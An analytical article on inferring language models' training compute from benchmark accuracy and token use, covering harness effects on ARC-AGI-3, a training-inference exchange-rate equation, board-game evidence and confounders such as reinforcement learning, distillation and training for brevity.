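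In 2025, open models as a group appeared to reason at greater length than closed ones, using 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. The gap was about threefold on simple factual questions, such as naming the capital of Australia, and less than twofold on mathematics and logic puzzles. Nearly all the models solved the mathematics problems, so their token counts there can be compared at about equal accuracy. But the study used only five factual questions, six mathematics problems and a few puzzles, with five attempts at each.

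Nous Research had to use total output tokens because the separate reasoning counts were often wrong. Anthropic's API, for example, then returned the length of the reasoning summary. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, then newly released, was a clear exception to the study's finding. On one problem about apple trees, it averaged 268 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,104 for DeepSeek's R1-0528.

The division between open and closed models had become less clear by the time of *OckBench*. DeepSeek-V3.2 used far more tokens than GPT-5.2 at low effort, but it matched the accuracy of OpenAI's older o4-mini at high effort with almost exactly the same number of tokens. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, averaged 36,212 tokens, more than most of the open models tested. Closed models still led in token efficiency in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at every effort setting from low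 to max, no other model matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index with fewer output tokens per task. Astra used about 27,000 per task at max effort.

### The effect of the harness

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can vary for the same model. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

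The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
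| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both are at max effort. There, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, it beat its best Standard result by 34 points. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

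ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the points for each model's effort settings, and these lines typically rise and then level off. Astra's results do not fit that pattern. With the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at low effort than at no effort, and max effort had the highest score and the lowest cost. A model that works out a game quickly probably takes fewer actions and so sends fewer requests. On a chart of score against cost, Astra would appear to score worse as spending increased.

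*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described the problem. The harness ARC Prize used in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same effect.

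Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate the progress between two models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

### What a published curve should state

Most published scores come with too little information to place them on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit, and 46% no number of permitted submissions. A usable accuracy-token curve should state:

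- the exact model version and effort setting, and whether a fallback model answered any of the questions;
- which questions the evaluators used, how many there were, and how they chose them;
- whether the token count includes input, cached input and hidden reasoning, and whose tokenizer it uses;
- whether each point shows the tokens allowed or the average number used, and how many runs reached the limit;
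- whether the points come from effort settings, shortened traces, repeated samples or one long run;
- how many answers the model could submit, what feedback it received, and whether the first, last or best answer counted;
- which tools the harness supplied, how much earlier reasoning it kept, and what it did when the conversation became too long;
- any limits on time, money or the number of requests;
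- the number of runs per question and the uncertainty in each score;
- the token counts and scores as numbers, over a range that overlaps with the curves of other models. OpenAI's original chart for o1 had no figures on its compute axis, and the published ARC-AGI results for o1 and o3 never compared them at the same cost.

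## Estimating training compute from equal-budget comparisons

If two models have the same inference budget, a larger budget can't explain a difference between their scores, so that difference is better evidence about training than the raw scores are. But the budget can be measured in tokens, computation, money or time, and the choice can change which model scores higher.

### Four kinds of equal budget

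Suppose a model called Large has 100 billion active parameters, costs $10 per million output tokens and generates 50 tokens a second. Another, called Small, has 10 billion active parameters, costs $5 and generates 400 tokens a second. With 1,000 tokens per question, Large scores 40% and Small scores 25%. Both gain 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens per question.

| Held equal | Budget per question | Tokens (Large) | Tokens (Small) | Score (Large) | Score (Small) |
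|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 45% |
| FLOP | 2 × 10^15 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 60% | 65% |
| Money | $0.10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 51% |
| Time | 200 seconds | 10,000 | 80,000 | 60% | 63% |

Large wins at equal tokens and equal money, while Small wins at equal FLOP and equal time.

The money and time a task takes also depend on how the provider runs the model. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia's H100 costs $0.13 per million tokens if each user receives 119 tokens a second and $0.44 if each receives 217. The choice of chip can matter even more. At 85 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system produces about nine times as many tokens per dollar as AMD's MI300X. Equal spending can therefore buy very different amounts of computation, even with the same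 model.

The best way to check a training compute claim is to compare models at equal FLOP, because FLOP doesn't depend on prices or chips. Outsiders who don't know the number of active parameters can compare models at equal tokens instead, but they then have to adjust for an estimated difference in compute per token.

### The equation

When budgets are unequal, a simple model treats training and inference as separate contributions to the score:

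score = a + α × log₁₀(C) + β × log₁₀(I) + error

C is training compute and I is inference compute per question, both in FLOP. A tenfold increase in C adds α to the score, and a tenfold increase in I adds β. The constant a covers everything else that affects the score, such as the quality of the training data. An analyst can estimate a, α and β from models with known training and inference compute.

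Percentage scores are hard to use here because they flatten near 100. One solution is to use the logit, as Gundlach and colleagues did for prices. Another is to combine many benchmarks into a single capability scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. That method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and it doesn't assume any relationship between capability and training compute, an assumption that would partly determine the answer in advance. But equal-budget comparisons would require placing each effort setting on the scale separately.

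Some evidence supports both logarithmic terms. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the figure was 17 points, with much more scatter. The GPQA trend begins at about 10^24 FLOP because most models below that did little better than guessing.

At inference, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that pass@k often follows this pattern over four orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports it on most tasks as reasoning effort rises from low to high.

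The training-inference exchange rate, α/β, is the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference compute needed to make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. If α is 14 points and β is 10, the rate is 1.4, so a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to reach the same score.

### Solving for training compute

Rearranging the equation, and leaving out the error term, gives

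log₁₀(C) = (score − a − β × log₁₀(I)) ÷ α

It is usually easier to compare the unknown model with a reference model of known training compute. If both have the same a, it cancels out:

log₁₀(C₂/C₁) = (score₂ − score₁)/α − log₁₀(I₂/I₁)/r

where r is the exchange rate and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the reference and unknown models.

Suppose the reference model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the unknown model scores 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond with a third of the inference compute. With α at 12 points and r at 1.4, the difference in scores contributes 0.5 orders of magnitude and the saving in inference compute adds another 0.34. The estimate is therefore 6.9 times the reference model's training compute, or 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ignoring the difference in inference compute would have given 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

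If the two models use equal inference compute, the last term is zero and the exchange rate no longer matters. This is the main advantage of an equal-budget comparison, because α is easier to measure than r. But an outsider who wrongly believes the budgets are equal still gets the wrong answer. If the estimate of inference compute is off by a factor of k, the estimate of training compute is off by a factor of k^(1/r):

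| Exchange rate | Inference compute wrong by 3 times | Inference compute wrong by 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1.16 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Someone who counted only the visible tokens in OpenAI's example usage record would underestimate inference compute by a factor of about seven and therefore, at a rate of 1.4, overestimate training compute by a factor of about four.

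Epoch AI lists an uncertainty of about 3 points for many GPQA Diamond results, so the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about 4 points. When α is 12, an error of that size can change the training compute estimate by a factor of about 2.3.

Assuming that both models have the same a can cause much larger errors. In Epoch AI's tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3.1-70B, released in July 2024, scored 45%. Both received the same prompt, with an instruction to think step by step. If they also used similar inference compute, the 12-point difference would imply that Llama took ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's actual figure for Llama is 7.9 × 10^24, about 27 times lower. Part of that error may be noise, but developers had also learned to build better models with the same compute in the year between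 the two releases.

### Evidence from board games

The cleanest measurement of the exchange rate comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied the board game Hex. Two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and a larger search uses more inference compute.

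Jones saved 2,800 versions of the models at different stages of training, had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair, and used the results to calculate each version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. A tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search, which is an exchange rate of log₁₀(15), or 1.18. The exchange stops at one position per move because the search can't be reduced further.

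Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less inference compute than training compute, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

All the models learned the same game by the same method, and their compute was known. These are much better conditions than anyone has for commercial language models. But the largest training runs took about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold, and a search through board positions only loosely resembles a chain of reasoning.

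Even in Hex, the exchange rate between training and inference compute is not constant. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated and extended the experiment. Among weak players, saving one order of magnitude of training compute required about 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Among strong players, it required only about 0.7, since 1.1 orders of inference compute replaced 1.6 orders of training compute. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because a larger network could not reach that level without more search.

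### Evidence from other techniques

Villalobos and Atkinson studied several ways to exchange training compute for inference compute in language and image models. They measured how far each exchange could go before it became inefficient, which they defined as a marginal rate worse than six to one.

| Technique | Training compute exchanged (orders) | Inference compute exchanged (orders) | Average rate |
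|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Removing unimportant weights (pruning) | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Sampling many answers, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Sampling many answers, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Using smaller models or pruning reduces inference compute but requires more training compute, while sampling many answers reduces training compute but requires more inference compute. The figures for sampling come from AlphaCode, an early programming model. Where automatic tests make answers easy to check, the range of six orders of magnitude extends far beyond the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it.

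They could not calculate a rate for chain of thought, the technique closest to what reasoning models do now. At the time, a model either wrote out its steps or did not, so there was no series of budgets to compare. For most language tasks, they expected that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. They excluded tasks that depend on specific facts, which extra inference can't supply if the model never learned them.

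Most of these exchanges work over only one or two orders of magnitude. Combining techniques might extend the range to two or three, but Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect more than three or four. The equation is therefore unreliable for comparing models with very different budgets, even if the rate is accurate. For example, the gap between o3 and OpenAI's smallest reasoning model was four orders of magnitude.

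A developer's spending is a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer minimising its total compute for a given level of performance should divide it between training and inference in the ratio r to 1. If r is 1.4, training gets 58% of the total. The article assumes that r is 1 for simplicity and notes that this assumption only has to hold near the developer's actual choices.

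The same reasoning can be used to estimate the exchange rate from how a lab divides its compute. The article cites an old claim that OpenAI generated 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, when models typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training would take as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. If OpenAI had divided its compute optimally, the exchange rate would be 30/36, or about 0.8. This is a very rough estimate, since OpenAI was running several models of different sizes and could not have known demand in advance.

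### The estimate from public evaluation runs

Ruiloba Portilla, whose MIRI fellowship project also produced the 73-fold price trend, estimated the exchange rate for recent language models. He matched scores and output token counts from Artificial Analysis with training compute figures from Epoch AI. He sorted the runs into training compute bands half an order of magnitude wide, then into eight bands by token count, and averaged the ten highest scores in each combination.

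For GPQA Diamond, he read off how many tokens models in each training-compute band needed to score 70%. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about ten times as much compute needed 111,300. These appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions. If each run included every question once, the averages were about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question.

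Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the models with the smaller training budget needed 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens, but his counts give a difference of only 1.16 orders, since 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4 and log₁₀(14.4) is 1.16. A difference of 1.4 orders would require about 2.8 million tokens from the less-trained models. The article gives no other counts that would explain the higher figure. The exchange rate would be 1.4 if the average training compute of the two bands differed by only 0.83 orders, but the article applies the 1.4 to the token counts.

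The difference between 1.16 and 1.4 is probably smaller than the uncertainty in either, because the counts come from interpolating between token bands. If the runs covered three orders of magnitude, each of the eight bands would be about 0.38 orders wide, which is more than the difference of 0.24. On a different benchmark of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about one order of magnitude more tokens than models trained with 10^24 to 10^25, a rate of about 1.

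He describes 1.4 as consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two. But they compared inference compute, while he compared tokens. Models with more training compute usually have more active parameters, so each of their tokens takes more FLOP. If active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as under the Chinchilla scaling law, a tenfold increase in training compute comes with a 3.2-fold increase in FLOP per token. That is half an order, which has to come off the rate:

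rate in FLOP = rate in tokens − 0.5

The estimates of 1.16 and 1.4 would then become 0.66 and 0.9, both below Villalobos and Atkinson's range. The correction is smaller if developers put the extra training compute into more data instead of larger models. An outsider can estimate training compute from a rate in tokens or a rate in FLOP, as long as the budget is in the same unit.

### The gpt-oss comparison

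Ruiloba Portilla also compared two models that have much more in common, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released them on the same day in August 2025, with the same tokenizer and the same three effort settings, and describes a single post-training process for both.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
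| Training compute, Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | 5.49 × 10^23 | 4.94 × 10^24 |

The larger model took about nine times as much training compute as the smaller one. Because it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, comparing the two at equal tokens is nearly the same as comparing them at equal FLOP. The larger model scored higher at every token budget.

For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla used four scores, from two models each run at low and high effort. The difference between the two models' scores at the same effort, divided by log₁₀(9), gives α. The difference between one model's scores at the two efforts, divided by the change in the logarithm of its token count, gives β. Each benchmark therefore has two values of α and two of β, and each pair would match if the simple equation were right.

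On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, β was 5.15 times as high for the larger model as for the smaller one. But on tau2-bench, which tests models as customer service agents, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens, so no single exchange rate can describe both benchmarks.

Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score on a benchmark like SciCode by 10 points. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds 2 points for the smaller model and 10.3 for the larger one, then a tenfold increase in training compute is worth five tenfold increases in tokens at the smaller model's rate, and about one at the larger model's. A threefold error in inference compute would then shift the training estimate by a factor of 1.2 or 3.1, depending on which model's rate is used. The ratio between the two models' gains, 5.15, is unreliable if the smaller model gained very little,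 because a change of a point or two in its scores could double or halve the ratio.

Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model benefits more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, and he found roughly this pattern using a difficulty ranking from Epoch AI. He also argues that inference is the best substitute for training compute on hard, long tasks, but his results suggest the opposite. Inference can replace training compute only if the smaller model improves with more tokens, and it improves least on hard tasks.

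Difficulty can change β within a benchmark too. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 160 questions that asked for the most plausible explanation. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 86.3% overall, and from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the questions that people found hardest. An evaluator could therefore get a very different exchange rate from the same model by choosing easier or harder questions.

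With only low and high effort, Ruiloba Portilla's slopes also miss what happens in between. *MemoReason* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b at all three settings, on reasoning questions about facts and on matching questions about invented ones:

| Effort | Factual questions | Fictitious questions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% |

Extra tokens raised accuracy up to medium effort and lowered it beyond that, and the 95% confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero. Comparing only low and high effort would show small gains of 1.9 and 0.7 points.

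The ninefold difference in training compute needs checking as well. Dividing each of Epoch AI's figures by six times the active parameters implies about 25 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 161 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, the latter ten times as many as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on. The larger model may have had far more training, including reinforcement learning, or the estimates may assume higher chip utilisation than the chips achieved. If both models had processed the same number of tokens, the larger one would have used only 1.4 times as much compute, and the same difference in scores would give an α about six times as high.

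Total parameters may also explain some of the difference in scores. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker performance on GPQA to its size. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters to store knowledge in, but most of these do not count towards training compute. The comparison is useful because so much else is the same, but with only two models, we can't separate the effect of training compute from that of total size.

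### Weaknesses in the wider analysis

The main estimate of the exchange rate covers many more models than the gpt-oss comparison, but those models differ in more ways. Averaging the ten best runs in each band also favours bands with more runs. Suppose the scores in every band average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten best of 100 runs would average about 67%, while the ten best of 20 would average about 58%. At 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, that gap would look like a sixfold difference in training compute, even though scores in both bands had the same distribution.

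The runs that make up a curve also come from different models. The 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens on GPQA Diamond are roughly what groups of high-scoring models used, not what one model needed to catch up with another by reasoning for longer. Some of these may be reasoning models and others not, so changes in training method affect the result along with training compute.

Release dates add to the problem, as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-70B showed. If the models with less training compute are mostly newer, they will need fewer tokens than older models with the same training compute, and the exchange rate will look too low. If they are mostly older, it will look too high. Newer models do not always have more training compute. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. Ruiloba Portilla had too few runs to compare release periods and training compute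 together, so he compared release periods separately and could not tell whether the exchange rate is changing.

The token counts are also amounts that the models used, not budgets that an evaluator set. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that both gpt-oss models, like most models in Prucs and colleagues' tests, used more tokens on the questions they got wrong. Some of the extra tokens in the lower training band may therefore come from failed answers rather than being needed to match a better-trained model.

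Training compute is uncertain for most closed models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, gives three levels of confidence, each with a 90% interval:

| Confidence | Error either way |
|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times |
| Likely | 10 times |
| Speculative | 31 times |

A band half an order of magnitude wide covers a factor of only 3.2, so even a "confident" figure could put a model in the wrong band, and a "speculative" one could be wrong by three bands. Random errors of this kind mix strong and weak models, which makes the bands look more alike. They therefore tend to understate both the importance of training compute and the exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that these errors are large enough to affect his result.

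### Estimates based on benchmark scores

The exchange rate would be partly circular if any of the training compute figures came from benchmark scores. Epoch AI imputed compute from scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and combined scores with other evidence for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. It also used scores to estimate compute for GPT-4o, one of 11 models in a study of Chinese and other AI developers. The scores it used for imputation include GPQA results, and the estimate of 1.4 is based on GPQA Diamond.

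Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train but scores 12 points higher than expected because it writes long answers. With α at 12, Epoch AI's method would estimate its training compute at 10^25 FLOP. An analyst comparing scores with training compute would then credit those 12 points to training rather than inference. Models like this would raise α, lower β and make the exchange rate too high. They would also make the equation fit the data better than it should, because a similar equation produced part of the data.

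Epoch AI reduced this risk by not imputing compute for reasoning models such as o1. But an analysis that needs training compute must then leave out those models, for which the exchange rate matters most.

Ruiloba Portilla took the training compute of closed models from an Epoch AI file, but it is unclear how many imputed figures he used. In January 2025, Epoch AI kept its 11 imputed figures out of its main database because they were too speculative. Its current guide explains how to filter out such figures, which suggests that the database now contains some. Epoch AI also tells researchers there to exclude them from any study of benchmarks and compute. The appendix to Ruiloba Portilla's article lists the processing steps for each chart but does not mention this filter.

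The database records how Epoch AI estimated each model's compute, so anyone with his data could test for circularity. They could remove the estimates based on benchmark scores, recalculate the token counts at 70% on GPQA Diamond, and see how much the exchange rate changes. Any check of a developer's claim should filter its reference models the same way. This would leave mostly open models, whose parameter counts and training tokens are public.

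## What else changes the number of tokens a model needs

The constant a covers everything that affects the score apart from training and inference compute. Even with accurate compute figures for the reference models, an outsider can mistake a difference in a for a difference in training compute, as the example of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-70B showed.

Such a difference moves the whole curve on a plot of accuracy against tokens, so the model reaches each score with fewer tokens or gets a higher score from the same number. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a model that needs half as many tokens as another appears to have had 1.6 times as much training compute, and one that needs a tenth as many, 5.2 times as much. Most of the causes below make training compute look larger than it was, but overtraining makes it look smaller, and reinforcement learning can do either.

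### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can raise the curve of performance against reasoning length, so the model answers better at the same length. It can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, which moves it further along the same curve.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the two effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He assumed Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each benchmark, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and extended it back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the gain at the same length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

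| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 17 points on MATH Level 5 and 12 on GPQA Diamond. At those rates, the full gains of 34 and 24 points would each look like a hundredfold increase in compute, and the gains at equal token counts would look like increases of 2.3 and 5.6 times. Ord puts the true increase for the first reasoning models at something like 1%. Comparing models at equal token counts therefore removes most of the error, but the remaining error is still larger than the average error of Epoch AI's original method on one benchmark and about equal to it on the other.

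The split depends on the assumption about the older model. If Anthropic made other improvements before the reasoning training, reinforcement learning contributed even less at the same length. The AIME figure is the least reliable, because the older model scored so close to zero that a straight line probably fits badly there. Ord says an S-shaped curve would give a larger gain at the same length, but one still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

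These results describe a small amount of reinforcement learning. For larger amounts, Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both appear to cover a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for inference, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

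A later OpenAI chart seems consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. By Ord's rule, that should have the same effect as using about three times as many tokens (half an order of magnitude), which is roughly the gap he finds between the two models' curves.

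Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but he doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord read the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. Denain cites a study, at much smaller scale, where one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much per order of magnitude of compute as another. He thinks OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently when it was a tiny part of the total, and that its efficiency has probably improved since.

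The dispute matters here because it decides which way the error runs:

| Tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | True increase in total training compute | Estimate with Ord's slope | Estimate with twice that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% of pretraining compute | 1.09 times | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% of pretraining compute | 5.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |

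The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3, where the estimate is too high. The second row covers a case where developers have already made reinforcement learning as large as pretraining, as xAI reportedly did with Grok 4. The estimate there is less than half the true increase if Ord is right about the slope, and nearly correct if the slope has doubled.

### The compute-equivalent gain

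In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg measure the whole benefit of reasoning in units of training compute. They read a compute figure for the reasoning model off an S-shaped curve, as in Epoch AI's method for undisclosed models, but they fit the curve to one developer's models. They then divide this figure by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was built from to get the compute-equivalent gain.

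On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1. Across the benchmarks and pairs of models, most estimates of this multiple, the compute-equivalent gain, fall between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. The actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%. An outsider who inferred a reasoning model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as if it were an ordinary model, would therefore overestimate it by roughly the compute-equivalent gain.

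Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to training and half to longer reasoning. Compute gains multiply, so a tenfold gain splits into two factors of about 3.2. They measured the training half by turning extended thinking off. Even with it off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, which at an exchange rate of 1.4 is equivalent to 1.6 to 2.2 times the training compute. At equal length, the gain from training is therefore only 1.4 to 1.9 times. Ord raises the same objection, which accounts for much of the difference between his split and theirs.

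The gain from reasoning also varies by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and reasoning helped little on GeoBench, which asks a model to guess a photograph's location, or on a test of creative writing. If a model is far ahead in mathematics but not on benchmarks like these, reasoning training is a more likely explanation than a large increase in pretraining.

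### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes solutions to many problems. The developer keeps the good ones, perhaps choosing the shorter of two correct solutions, and trains a smaller model (the student) to predict them token by token. The student learns direct solutions without having to find them by trial and error.

This takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, an account of Epoch AI's research, reasoning training typically took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP in early 2025. Reasoning training for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning,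 which relied heavily on data generated by other models, took less than 10^20 FLOP.

Distillation can save pretraining compute too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

An estimate of training compute based on a student's scores will therefore tend to be too high. Suppose a developer truthfully reports 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a student, but the student's curve matches that of an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP. An outsider would conclude that the reported figure was five times too low, even though the European Commission lets developers leave out the teacher's compute.

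The effect of distillation on token counts depends on the teacher, because a student model learns to be concise from a concise teacher but may not from a long-winded one. The smaller of the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in *OckBench* averaged more than 41,000 tokens per problem.

Reference models can also be distilled from other models. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek partly distilled DeepSeek-V3 from an early version of R1. An outsider who uses such a model as the reference will underestimate the unknown model's training compute, because the reference has a high score for its low training compute.

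Two things might help an outsider tell whether a model was distilled. Distillation passes on what the teacher model can already do, so it is a poor explanation for a model that beats every possible teacher. Denain also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A large drop in performance on unfamiliar kinds of task would therefore be a reason to suspect distillation, though far from proof.

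### Training for brevity

Developers can also train a model directly to use fewer tokens. This can take very little compute, and it may leave accuracy unchanged.

In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 30 examples cut its token use by about 30% at similar accuracy. If each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. Another model in the study matched QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, with 7,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000.

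*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports larger savings from TokenProbe. A model with 0.6 billion parameters used 2.9 times fewer tokens and became slightly more accurate, from 40.7% to 42.3%. Another model used 4.2 times fewer tokens. Two methods that shortened the reasoning without training did much worse, with accuracy falling to 16.0% and 10.3%. The trained model learned to leave out the less useful parts of its reasoning, which moved its curve of accuracy against tokens, while stopping a model early only moves it back along the same curve.

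Commercial models change in this way too. Du and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly as accurate as Opus 4.6 with about a quarter of the output. At an exchange rate of 1.4, these savings would look like the following increases in training compute:

| Change | Reduction in tokens | Apparent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 30 examples | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
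| Matching QwQ-32B | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| TokenProbe, 0.6-billion-parameter model | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| TokenProbe, largest saving | 4.2 times | 2.8 times |

The Opus figure may not apply to other work, since Opus 4.7 cost more per task than Opus 4.6 in a different comparison. No one outside Anthropic knows how much of the saving came from training for brevity. Denain points to evidence that models can do increasing amounts of reasoning in a single forward pass, without generating intermediate tokens, and adds that this trend may require larger models. If so, some of the fall in tokens would be evidence of more training compute.

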